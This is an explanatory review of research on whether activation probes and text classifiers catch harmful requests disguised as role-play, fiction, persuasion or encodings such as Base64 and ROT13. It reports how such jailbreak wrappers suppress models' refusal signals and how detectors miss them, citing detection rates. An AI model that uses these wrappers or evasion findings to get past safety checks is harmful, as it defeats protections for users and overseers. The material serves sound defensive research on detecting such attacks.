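# Do activation probes detect harmful requests disguised as fiction, role-play or code?

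## How harm probes work and how harmful requests are disguised

A harm probe is a small classifier that flags harmful requests to a language model by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Developers also guard chatbots with text classifiers, separate models that judge harm from the text alone. Both kinds of detector have to handle requests that users disguise by putting them inside a story, giving the chatbot a character to play, or writing them in a cipher. Whether a probe flags a disguised request depends on how the model represents the text and on the fairly simple calculation that turns activations into a classification.

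### From text to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the models that Tsatsos (2026) probed in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. A token's activation also depends on the tokens before it, so the vector for "shoot" differs between a sentence about cameras and a sentence about guns.

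A harm probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a separate probe at each layer on 3,600 examples from a safety benchmark with added attacks, and accuracy ranged from 76% in early layers to 93% in later ones. Early layers seem to hold little of the meaning that separates harmful from harmless text.

A linear probe scores a token with the formula

s = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the products and then adds b. Training sets w and b so that harmful examples score high. One common method is logistic regression, for which a few hundred labelled prompts can be enough. Another is to average the activations of harmful prompts, subtract the average for harmless ones, and use the difference as w. That difference is a harmfulness direction.

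The score depends only on how far x lies along w. As Tsatsos points out, moving an activation any distance at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. So a model could represent the harm in a disguised request along a direction at right angles to w without changing the probe's score.

A request of fifty tokens gives fifty scores, and the probe needs one. The step that combines them is pooling. Here is a toy case with invented activations of only two numbers each, w = (2, −1) and b = −1:

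| Token | Activation x | Score w·x + b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 |

Suppose a request contains three tokens whose probe scores have a mean of 1 and a maximum of 4. With a threshold of 1.5, a probe that takes the maximum flags the request, but a probe that takes the mean does not. If the same three tokens are surrounded by nine tokens of harmless story that each score −1, the maximum is still 4, but the mean falls to −0.5.

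This dilution is a problem on long inputs. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues from the AI developer Anthropic, addresses it with a moving average. Each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and the highest value reached is the final score. (The study first scales each score to between 0 and 1, a step the toy case skips.) On the three tokens above, this gives 2, and it drops only to about 1.75 if all nine story tokens come first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) instead averages over a sliding window, so that one isolated spike does not cause the input to be flagged. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes attention probes, which learn from data how much weight to give each token position.

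In the toy case, the story doesn't change the scores of the original tokens. In a real model, though, text placed before a request also changes the activations of the request tokens, so a story can lower the score even for a probe that takes the maximum.

### Errors, ranking and thresholds

At a given threshold, a probe has a miss rate, the share of harmful inputs it fails to flag, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Researchers often also report AUROC (or AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 means that every harmful input scores above every harmless one.

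A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most disguised harmful requests. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 5 because that works on plainly worded requests. Five disguised harmful requests then score 6, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3, and five harmless ones score 3.2, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5. The harmful request scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96. But only one harmful request scores above 5, so the miss rate is 80%. A threshold of 3.3 would have caught four of the five with no false alarms, but the developer can't know that without labelled examples of the disguise.

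Scores shift like this even when requests are not disguised. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, share alarming words with unsafe ones. He set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, then ran the probes on toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. They caught between 19% and 34%, depending on which of four base models supplied the activations. The threshold accounts for a good part of this drop, but the probes also ranked prompts less well, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench.

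Ordinary AUROC has another weakness for anyone running a service, because most of it comes from false-alarm rates far above 1%. Even a 1% rate wrongly flags ten thousand of every million harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues therefore computed a version that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

### Framing and encoding

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts them into seven families, based on earlier classifications and 1,364 conversations in which students at Sapienza University of Rome tried to jailbreak a small Italian-English model. The families are impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation (such as claiming an administrator mode), persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and the gradual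 poisoning of a conversation.

For probes, the most important distinction is between the impersonation family and the encoding family. Impersonation covers role-play, fictional framing and what the taxonomy calls benign context framing, where the user claims that the request is for academic research or a controlled experiment. For example, the harmless request "How do I bake bread?" might become a bedtime story in which an old baker teaches his grandson the trade, or a question from someone who says she is writing a textbook for catering students. The context changes, but the words "bake bread" can still appear in plain text.

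Encoding removes the recognizable words from a request. In ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, "bake bread" becomes "onxr oernq". In Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, it becomes "YmFrZSBicmVhZA==". Character substitution gives something like "b4k3 br34d", which a person can still read but the model receives as different tokens. The taxonomy's encoding family also includes rare languages, instructions hidden in code comments or data files, and paraphrases, which remain readable.

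*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark for text classifiers, makes a similar distinction. Its taxonomy classes Base64, ciphers and drawings made of characters as obfuscation, and puts personas and hypotheticals in a separate group. Real prompts don't always fit a single category. Most of the Sapienza conversations carried more than one label, and a user can write a fictional character whose dialogue includes a Base64 string.

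According to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the two disguises also get past a model's own safety training for different reasons. Under competing objectives, training rewards the model for being both helpful and safe, and the prompt is written to favor helpfulness. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts claims such as "for educational purposes" in this category. Under mismatched generalization, the model learned a skill such as reading Base64 from its pretraining data, but the much smaller safety training never covered requests written that way. Both explain why a model answers when it should refuse. A probe on the same model may still detect the request, since a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

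### The case for probes and the doubt about them

The argument for probes is strongest for encoded requests. A user gains little by sending a cipher that the chatbot can't read. If the chatbot can read it, the decoded content has to exist somewhere in its activations, where a probe could detect it. A separate text classifier is usually smaller than the model it protects, and if it can't decode the string, it has nothing harmful to flag. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues more generally that external guards can't see what happens inside the model. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes the principle of safety-capability parity, which holds that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it guards. A probe benefits from the model's ability to read the request, but its own formula, w·x + b, doesn't add to that ability.

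There is reasonably good evidence that small classifiers struggle with encoded requests. Waibl and colleagues encoded 620 harmful requests with Base64, ROT13 or character substitutions. Both versions of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million and 86 million parameters, detected none of them. The median detection rate was 54.7% for five dedicated jailbreak detectors and 91.4% for fourteen general-purpose language models prompted to judge harm. Some of these detections were reactions to the encoding rather than the harm. PIGuard, one of the dedicated detectors, flagged 79.5% of the harmful encoded requests and 79% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. These results support the claim that reading ability matters, but the benchmark didn't test probes, so it remains unclear whether a linear probe can recover what a capable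 model has read.

The argument may also fail if a model decodes a cipher only as it writes its answer, token by token. The activations available to a probe that stops at the end of the prompt would then contain little information about the harmful request.

Probes are also attractive because they need little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds roughly 25% more computation. Their probes, trained to spot requests about biological weapons, added almost none and performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. At the time, nobody had attacked those probes directly.

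A probe that scores well may have learned only vocabulary, because in most training sets the harmful examples use different words from the harmless ones. Tsatsos cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that their probes relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, that simple word-count classifiers did equally well, and that both failed on new kinds of data. His own results are more mixed. On XSTest, where alarming words occur in both classes, his probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench the range was 0.67 to 0.84 against 0.64, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

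Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found something similar in a related task. They built a probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to detect both violations of written rules and unsafe content, and tested it on eleven datasets, leaving each one out of training when they tested on it. A word-count model matched the probe's average AUROC of 0.728. But on the regulatory dataset from which they had removed the giveaway text, the probe scored 0.78 and the word-count model 0.52.

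A probe that has mostly learned to detect harmful vocabulary should still flag many harmful requests framed as fiction or role-play, because the framing often leaves that vocabulary in place. It should also flag harmless crime fiction but miss encoded requests, where the words are hidden. Encoding is therefore the harder test of whether a probe detects meaning. A high detection rate on role-play prompts is weak evidence that it does, unless harmless prompts with the same framing score low.

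### Three questions

A probe that misses a disguised request may have failed at any of three points, and a single detection rate does not show which.

A probe can detect a disguised harmful request only if the model's activations represent the harm. If a model can't decode a cipher, for example, its activations contain no information about the hidden request, so no probe on that model will find it. Researchers can test whether a model represents the harm by training a new probe on disguised examples. But if every harmful example is disguised and every harmless one is plain, the new probe may learn to recognise the disguise instead of the harm.

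A probe can miss information about harmfulness that is present in a model's activations. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, shows this using requests without any disguise. He trained probes on broad sets of harmful and harmless prompts for five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they ranked held-out prompts almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 pairs of requests that shared a topic and a similar form, with one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. Probes trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models where he tried it, so those models' activations contained information that the original probes had missed.

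A probe flags a request when its score crosses a threshold. On the same pairs, the thresholds Schwarz set on the broad data caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Three other types of classifier, fitted to the same broad data, raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Sadhu and colleagues likewise found that their direction still worked on new datasets within the same family of tasks, but a fixed threshold did not.

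The fix depends on why the probe fails. If the threshold is wrong, the developer can reset it using labelled examples of the disguise, though this causes some additional false alarms. If the probe reads the wrong direction in the activations, it needs retraining on disguised requests, both harmful and harmless. If the model does not represent the harm as it processes the request, the developer has to monitor something else, perhaps the activations while the model writes its answer or the answer itself.

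## Measurements inside the model when a request is wrapped in role-play

A role-play prompt usually leaves the harmful request in plain words, so a chatbot that answers it has processed the request and responded anyway. Researchers looking for where refusal fails inside the model have found that, in several open models, harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different activations at the request tokens, but most of that difference is gone by the assistant-start tokens, where the answer begins. This is fairly encouraging for harm probes, but some jailbreaks also weaken the difference at the request tokens, and a difference between averages doesn't show whether a probe with a fixed threshold will flag any of these requests.

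### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In ordinary training data, a model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so a probe trained on this data could learn to detect either the harm or the coming refusal. A successful jailbreak removes the refusal, so a probe that had learned to detect refusal would miss the harmful requests that the model answers.

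In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in three open chat models, Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-instruct-8B and Qwen2-instruct-7B. They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow the instruction and open the model's turn. Although the markers have no meaning of their own, removing them reduced refusal of plainly harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

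The researchers used the model's mistakes to find out what each position represents. They averaged the activations of harmful requests the model had refused and, separately, those of harmless requests it had answered. They then compared harmful requests the model had answered with both averages, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the last instruction token, the answered harmful requests were mostly closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last template token, they were closer to the answered harmless requests. Harmless requests the model had wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. So at the last instruction token, activations group by whether the request is harmful, and at the last template token, they group by whether the model refuses it.

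The researchers also tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions affect the model's answers. After each request they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of a harmless request turned "No" into "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", which is itself a kind of refusal. The researchers had to adjust the experiment by wording the question differently for different models and by adding the refusal direction to the template tokens as well, because it had almost no effect otherwise. Still, the opposite effects are good evidence that the two directions are distinct.

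### The safety relay

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) applied this distinction to role-play. They took 520 harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. To give an invented example, a request for steps to forge a passport could be paired with a request for steps to renew one. They put both versions into four wrappers: an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence briefing, a red-team exercise (a staged attack that tests defences) and a historical case study.

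The wrappers reduced refusals on all four models tested: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests. Averaged over the wrappers, they refused 0% to 10.4% of the wrapped ones.

To measure what changed inside, the researchers took the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations at a given layer. Call it r for plain requests and δ for wrapped ones. Their score compares the two:

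ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in δ and r. The denominator is the squared length of r, plus a tiny constant, omitted here, that prevents division by zero. The result is the share of the plain contrast that remains along its original direction, so 1 means all of it and 0 means none. With invented vectors r = (4, 0) and δ = (3.2, 1), ρ is (3.2 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.8. The second component of δ adds nothing because it is perpendicular to r.

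Chowdhury and colleagues computed ρ at the request tokens and again at the assistant-start tokens. They looked only at requests that the model refused when plain, and separated those where the wrapper reversed the refusal from those where the refusal held. These are the AdvBench scores, averaged over the wrappers and the last quarter of the layers:

| Model | Request tokens, refusal reversed | Request tokens, refusal held | Assistant-start tokens, refusal reversed | Assistant-start tokens, refusal held |
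|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | no cases | 0.07 | no cases |

The request-token scores are nearly the same whether the jailbreak worked or not. Most of the contrast disappears at the assistant-start tokens, and more of it disappears when the model complies. The researchers call the link between the two positions the "safety relay" and its weakening "safety-relay attenuation". HarmBench showed the same pattern, with somewhat higher assistant-start scores in the first three models, at 0.17 to 0.25 for reversed refusals and 0.35 to 0.40 where refusal held. Some of the groups where refusal held were very small (four requests for Llama under the academic wrapper), but the gap between reversed and held refusals remained when the researchers excluded small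 groups and used one common reference direction.

Wrapping a request in role-play mostly shrinks the contrast, but also changes its direction. In Llama, the contrast kept 99% of its length at the request tokens and 29% at the assistant-start tokens, where its cosine similarity to the contrast without the wrapper was 0.47. The amount left also depended on the wrapper's wording. At the request tokens, the academic and military wrappers left 66% to 77% of the contrast, and the historical one left 82% to 89%.

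The request-token result is partly expected. Each wrapper puts its task and rules after the request, where they cannot change the activations of the request tokens, because these models process text from left to right. Only the persona and the opening of the scenario come early enough to have an effect. The requests in each pair also differ only in the words that make one of them harmful, and some difference at those words would probably survive almost any framing. The drop at the assistant-start tokens was less predictable, because those tokens come after everything else in the prompt.

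For the Llama and Qwen models, the comparison also mixes the effect of role-play with the effect of removing a system message. Their plain prompts began with a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, while their wrapped prompts had none. Gemma's template doesn't accept system messages, so its prompts had none in either condition. Its scores look like those of the other models, which is some evidence that the missing message doesn't explain the results, but it comes from only one model.

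A separate experiment kept the system message policy fixed and varied the parts of the wrapper. Averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, refusal still fell from 78.0% on plain requests to 4.4% under the full wrapper, so removing the system message can't be the main reason that models comply. Each part had little effect alone. The models gave harmful help on 13.9% of plain requests, 17.7% with only a persona, 19.3% with only a scenario and 26.4% with only the closing task and rules. The rate rose to 65.8% with the scenario and closing instructions together, and to 80.2% when the persona was added. An automated judge produced these labels and marked about 16% of its judgements in the extended four-model data as uncertain, so the smaller differences are unreliable, but the jump from one part to two is large enough to take seriously. Testing a probe on harmful requests that add only "you are a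 pirate" is probably a poor guide to how it handles the role-play prompts that get past a model.

### Putting the refusal back

To test whether restoring the missing contrast at the assistant-start tokens also restores refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues added r − δ to those activations on wrapped harmful requests, trying many layers and strengths. On AdvBench, the best setting produced 100% refusal under all four wrappers in Llama, 92.3% to 100% in Gemma and 71.1% to 100% in Qwen2.5. Results for Qwen3 were erratic, with the best edit raising refusal by 100 percentage points under the historical wrapper but only 0.2 under the military one. Removing the contrast from plain harmful requests reduced refusal, and Qwen2.5 stopped refusing as many as 96.8% of the requests it had previously refused.

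These experiments show that the assistant-start activations influence refusal, but they overstate how well a repair would work, because the researchers computed each direction from the same requests they tested it on and then reported the best setting. They tested the repair only on harmful requests, so its effect on harmless ones is unknown.

A related edit shifted the assistant-start activations towards their average without the scenario, using a direction computed from other requests. Harmful answers fell by 54.5 percentage points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but refusals of the harmless counterparts rose by 33.5 and 87.4 points. After the edit, Gemma refused nearly everything. Both changes were smaller in the Qwen models, where harmful answers fell by 36.5 points in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3, and refusals of the harmless counterparts rose by 13.9 and 0.3 points.

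Before any edit in this experiment, the judge found harmful content in 32% to 43% of the answers to harmless requests in these wrappers. A model asked to simulate an attacker will apparently describe an attack even when the request inside doesn't call for one. A harmless request in a military attack scenario may therefore not be a harmless prompt, so a probe that flags it isn't clearly wrong.

### Why a preserved contrast can still go undetected

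ρ measures only the gap between two averages, while a probe's threshold is a fixed point on the scale. A ρ of 0.8 at the request tokens therefore doesn't mean that the probe will work about 80% as well as before.

Suppose a probe gives plain harmful requests an average score of 4 and plain harmless ones an average of 0, and the developer sets the threshold at 2. A wrapper then moves the averages to 0.7 and −2.5. The gap is now 3.2, which is 80% of the original. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

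| Requests | Harmful average | Harmless average | AUROC | Miss rate at threshold 2 | False-alarm rate at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0 | 0.998 | 2% | 2% |
| Wrapped | 0.7 | −2.5 | 0.988 | 90% | almost 0% |

The ranking barely changes, but the probe misses nine in ten of the wrapped harmful requests. Moving the threshold to −0.9, halfway between the average scores for wrapped harmful and wrapped harmless requests, would cut the miss rate to about 5%, but it would also flag 82% of plain harmless requests. The developer would need separate thresholds for role-play and other requests, and a reliable way to tell them apart.

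A wrapper could also raise both averages, for example to 5.7 and 2.5. The gap is again 3.2, but the probe catches almost every harmful request and flags 69% of the harmless role-play. The score ρ is 0.8 in both cases because subtracting one average from the other cancels any shift the two groups share.

The gap between average scores doesn't measure the spread within each group, so it doesn't guarantee good ranking either. If the wrapper tripled that spread and left the gap at 3.2, AUROC would fall to about 0.77. A trained probe may also use a direction other than r, so the gap itself could differ. The relay measurements therefore support the claim that the model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless role-play on average, but measuring a miss rate requires running a probe on wrapped prompts and counting the harmful ones it misses.

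### A detector built on the harmfulness signal

Latent Guard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, separately averages the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests at the last instruction token. For a new request, it computes the cosine similarity to the harmful average minus the similarity to the harmless average at each layer. It flags the request if the mean of this difference over all layers is above zero. At any one layer, this is a linear probe with bias b = 0, applied to an activation scaled to length 1.

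The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter text classifier from Meta, on prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model. The prompts came from three types of attack: meaningless suffixes found by automated search, persuasive rewrites of the request, and ready-made templates into which a request is inserted. The template example that they print is a persona, and the persuasion example presents the request as a hypothetical exercise with an educational purpose. These are the shares of harmful prompts that each detector caught:

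| Model that Latent Guard reads | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat-7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76.0% |
| Llama3-instruct-8B | Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-instruct-7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% |

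Latent Guard caught every template jailbreak on the two Llama models but missed nearly half of them on Qwen2, where the text classifier, Llama Guard 3, did much better. Both detectors performed poorly on persuasion attacks, and Llama Guard 3 was much worse than Latent Guard. These results fit the activation measurements by Zhao and colleagues. Most template and suffix attacks lowered the refusal score and often left the harmfulness score high, while persuasion sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero.

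The test behind the 100% figures did not include the necessary control of harmless requests wrapped in the same jailbreak templates, so it can't show whether Latent Guard detected the harmful request or the template around it. The harmless test prompts were plainly worded questions with alarming vocabulary, and Latent Guard correctly passed 78.5% to 100% of them.

Latent Guard also did poorly outside its training data. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot, the Llama3 and Qwen2 versions caught 31.7% and 34.0% of unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama2 version caught 72.7% but wrongly flagged about 65% of the safe messages. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding about 50 examples from the relevant category raised that to between 83% and 95%, but these figures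 cover only harmful texts, so they don't measure false alarms.

One likely reason is that models don't represent every kind of harm along a single direction. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each kind of harm in Qwen2, and the one for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the others. The refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions. A probe trained on one kind of harm may therefore transfer badly to another, even without a fictional framing.

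### Harm signals during the answer

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the measurement from the prompt to the answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and compared three kinds of jailbreak: a persona prompt, an attack that rewrites the request over several attempts, and one that hides it in a code-completion task. Near the end of the prompt, each left a different trace in Llama:

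| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | present | suppressed | strong |
| Rewriting | negative | present | strong |
| Code completion | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

The persona result agrees with the two earlier studies. The rewriting result is a little strange because the model complied despite showing a refusal signal, but the negative harmfulness score matches what Zhao and colleagues found for persuasion. Code completion scored almost like a harmless prompt on both measures.

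The harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its answer. Answers to persona and rewriting attacks produced activations much like those of ordinary harmful answers. Activations for answers to the code attack also differed from those for harmless answers, though less clearly. Because a wrapper may hide the harm in the prompt, a developer could also run a probe on the answer and stop generation when the probe's score gets too high.

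The evidence for that remedy is thin so far. Chua and colleagues measured each type of attack at the answer token where its signal peaked, but someone running a monitor wouldn't know which token that was. They also didn't report how often harmless fiction or code would cross a detection threshold. A harmful answer usually contains visibly harmful text, so a text classifier run on the output might do as well as a probe.

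HARC uses its measurements for training instead of detection. It fine-tunes a model so that activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions rise together, in both the prompt and the answer. In Llama, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, but the code attack's success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The code attack's activations were almost at right angles to both directions, which left the training little to amplify. A linear probe along the same harmfulness direction would have trouble detecting the attack for the same reason.

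### Why one study found less harmfulness

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) conflicts with the evidence so far that persona prompts mostly leave the model's internal harmfulness signal intact. The study tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, using Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. In most of these models, the jailbreaks that worked, including several persona prompts, noticeably lowered the similarity between the prompt's activations and a harmfulness direction. The size of the drop had no clear relationship with how often a jailbreak worked.

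Token position probably explains a good part of it. Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness direction from the tag that marks the end of the instruction, which they called the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues would class that tag as coming after the instruction, where activations reflect refusal. From the later studies, one would expect a drop there when a jailbreak succeeds. Ball and colleagues knew of related work linking the tag to refusal, and they also built a second direction from the average over all tokens. Averaging dilutes the refusal signal but doesn't isolate the request.

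The studies also make different comparisons. Ball and colleagues asked whether a jailbroken prompt scores lower than the same request without the jailbreak, while Chowdhury and colleagues asked whether a wrapped harmful request still scores higher than a wrapped harmless one. The answers can both be yes, so on this reading the studies don't contradict each other. In the worked example above, the harmful average falls from 4 to 0.7, but 80% of the gap between harmful and harmless requests remains. The fall in the harmful average is the kind of drop that would make a probe with a fixed threshold fail.

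The way researchers choose the direction seems less important. Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question into a harmless one with mostly the same words, and Chowdhury and colleagues also used closely matched pairs. Zhao and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with general instructions and harmless questions, which leaves more room for differences in topic and vocabulary. Results differed most between the two studies with matched pairs, so matching alone does not seem to explain them.

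Ball's four models don't overlap with those in the other three studies, so nobody can rule them out as a cause. Chowdhury and colleagues found similar request-token scores in four models from three families, which suggests that the choice among recent models matters little. But Latent Guard caught every template jailbreak on two models and barely half on the third, which suggests that the choice does matter. Ball's models are also older, and their safety training may have produced weaker harmfulness signals.

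The type of jailbreak clearly matters, and the evidence for this is the cleanest because it comes from comparisons within a study, with the same models, directions and token positions throughout. Zhao and colleagues found lower harmfulness under persuasion than under templates, and Chua and colleagues found it lower under rewriting than under a persona. Persuasion and rewriting change the words of the request, while templates and personas wrap the request without changing them. This suggests that the more of the request's wording a jailbreak keeps, the more harmfulness remains measurable at the request. The results would look the same if the harmfulness direction were largely tracking vocabulary, so separating the two explanations requires experiments that vary the framing and the goal independently.

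Prompt type can't be the whole explanation, because Ball's persona prompts should then have kept their harmfulness. Most likely, the conflicting persona results come from differences in measurement position and choice of comparison, and persuasion and rewriting do lower harmfulness.

The strongest signal was at the request tokens, which a deployed probe can't easily locate. Chowdhury and colleagues knew where these tokens were because they had written the wrappers, but a deployed probe receives one long message in which the request isn't marked. If it reads only the last token of the message, it will often be reading the wrapper's closing instructions. Scoring every token avoids this, but the signal is again diluted on long inputs.

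### Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed

Some probes in this literature predict whether a jailbreak will work, so their failures are not failures of harm detection. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts. They trained probes on activations at the final prompt token in five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every request was harmful, and the label recorded whether the model gave harmful help.

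A probe like this should give a low score to a clumsy jailbreak that the model will refuse, but a harm probe that did so would have missed a harmful request.

When the test attacks were of types seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then held each of the ten most successful attack methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the unseen method was typically below 70% on average and often worse than guessing. The probes transferred better only on Ministral-8B, which the researchers describe as not fine-tuned for safety. Small nonlinear networks were no better than linear probes at detecting a signal common to all the attacks.

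The relay measurements suggest why success should be harder to predict than harm. In Chowdhury and colleagues' data, the request-token contrast was about equal for successful and failed jailbreaks, and only the assistant-start contrast differed. A success probe reading the final token has to detect each attack's effect on refusal, and Chua and colleagues found that this effect differs between a persona, a rewrite and a code task. A harm probe can instead detect the request itself, which the attacks may have in common.

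Ball and colleagues found an edit that transfers between types of jailbreak. For each type, they computed the average change it makes to the activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other types. The average success rate dropped from 100% to less than 14% for every type they tried, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. An edit can restore refusal against many attacks even if the prompts share no feature that predicts which attacks will work, so this result conflicts with those of Kirch and colleagues less than it first appears to. Neither experiment measured how often a harm probe would flag the same prompts.

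## Experiments that change the wording or framing and hold the rest fixed

When a probe still detects harm in a role-play prompt, it may be responding to the harm itself or only to alarming words in the request. Experiments that change one part of a prompt and keep the rest fixed can separate these explanations. Results so far suggest that harm probes respond strongly to vocabulary and phrasing, though how strongly depends on the training data. One research group has built a detector for suspicious framing, but its results don't show how it would classify requests from honest fiction writers.

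### The logic of the comparisons

Suppose every prompt combines a goal, which may be harmful or harmless, with a framing, such as a plain question or a story. Three imaginary probes show why one test prompt isn't enough:

| Prompt | Probe that detects harm | Probe that detects fiction | Probe that detects alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal, asked bluntly | flags | passes | flags |
| Harmful goal, in a story with mild wording | flags | flags | passes |
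| Harmless goal with alarming words | passes | passes | flags |
| Harmless goal, in a story with mild wording | passes | flags | passes |

The first two probes look equally good if researchers test only harmful stories, and the first and third look equally good if they test only blunt requests. To tell all three apart, researchers have to test prompts that keep the phrasing but remove the harm, and prompts that keep the goal but change the framing.

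*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, but for a different kind of intent. In each pair of prompts, someone shares a thing they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The prompts end with the same message and differ only in the clause before it. The probe reads a token inside the shared message, so it can't succeed by reading the words at that position. The experiment uses eight phrasings of each intent and tests the probe on a phrasing left out of training. The experiments on harm control much less, because changing the harm usually means changing the words that express it.

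### Removing the harm and keeping the phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how probes respond when harmful content is removed from prompts but the phrasing is kept. They trained simple classifiers on the last-layer activation of the final prompt token, each using one dataset of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

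They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to "clean" the harmful requests by replacing each dangerous term with a harmless word that sounded or looked similar, while keeping the grammar and word count the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these prompts as harmless.

The probes wrongly flagged most of the cleaned prompts, which are harmless. Across three models, two sets of ordinary instructions and four sets of harmful requests, accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points. In the comparisons that paired MaliciousInstruct (harmful) with Dolly (ordinary), it fell from 100% to between 19% and 37%, meaning that the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 81% of the cleaned prompts.

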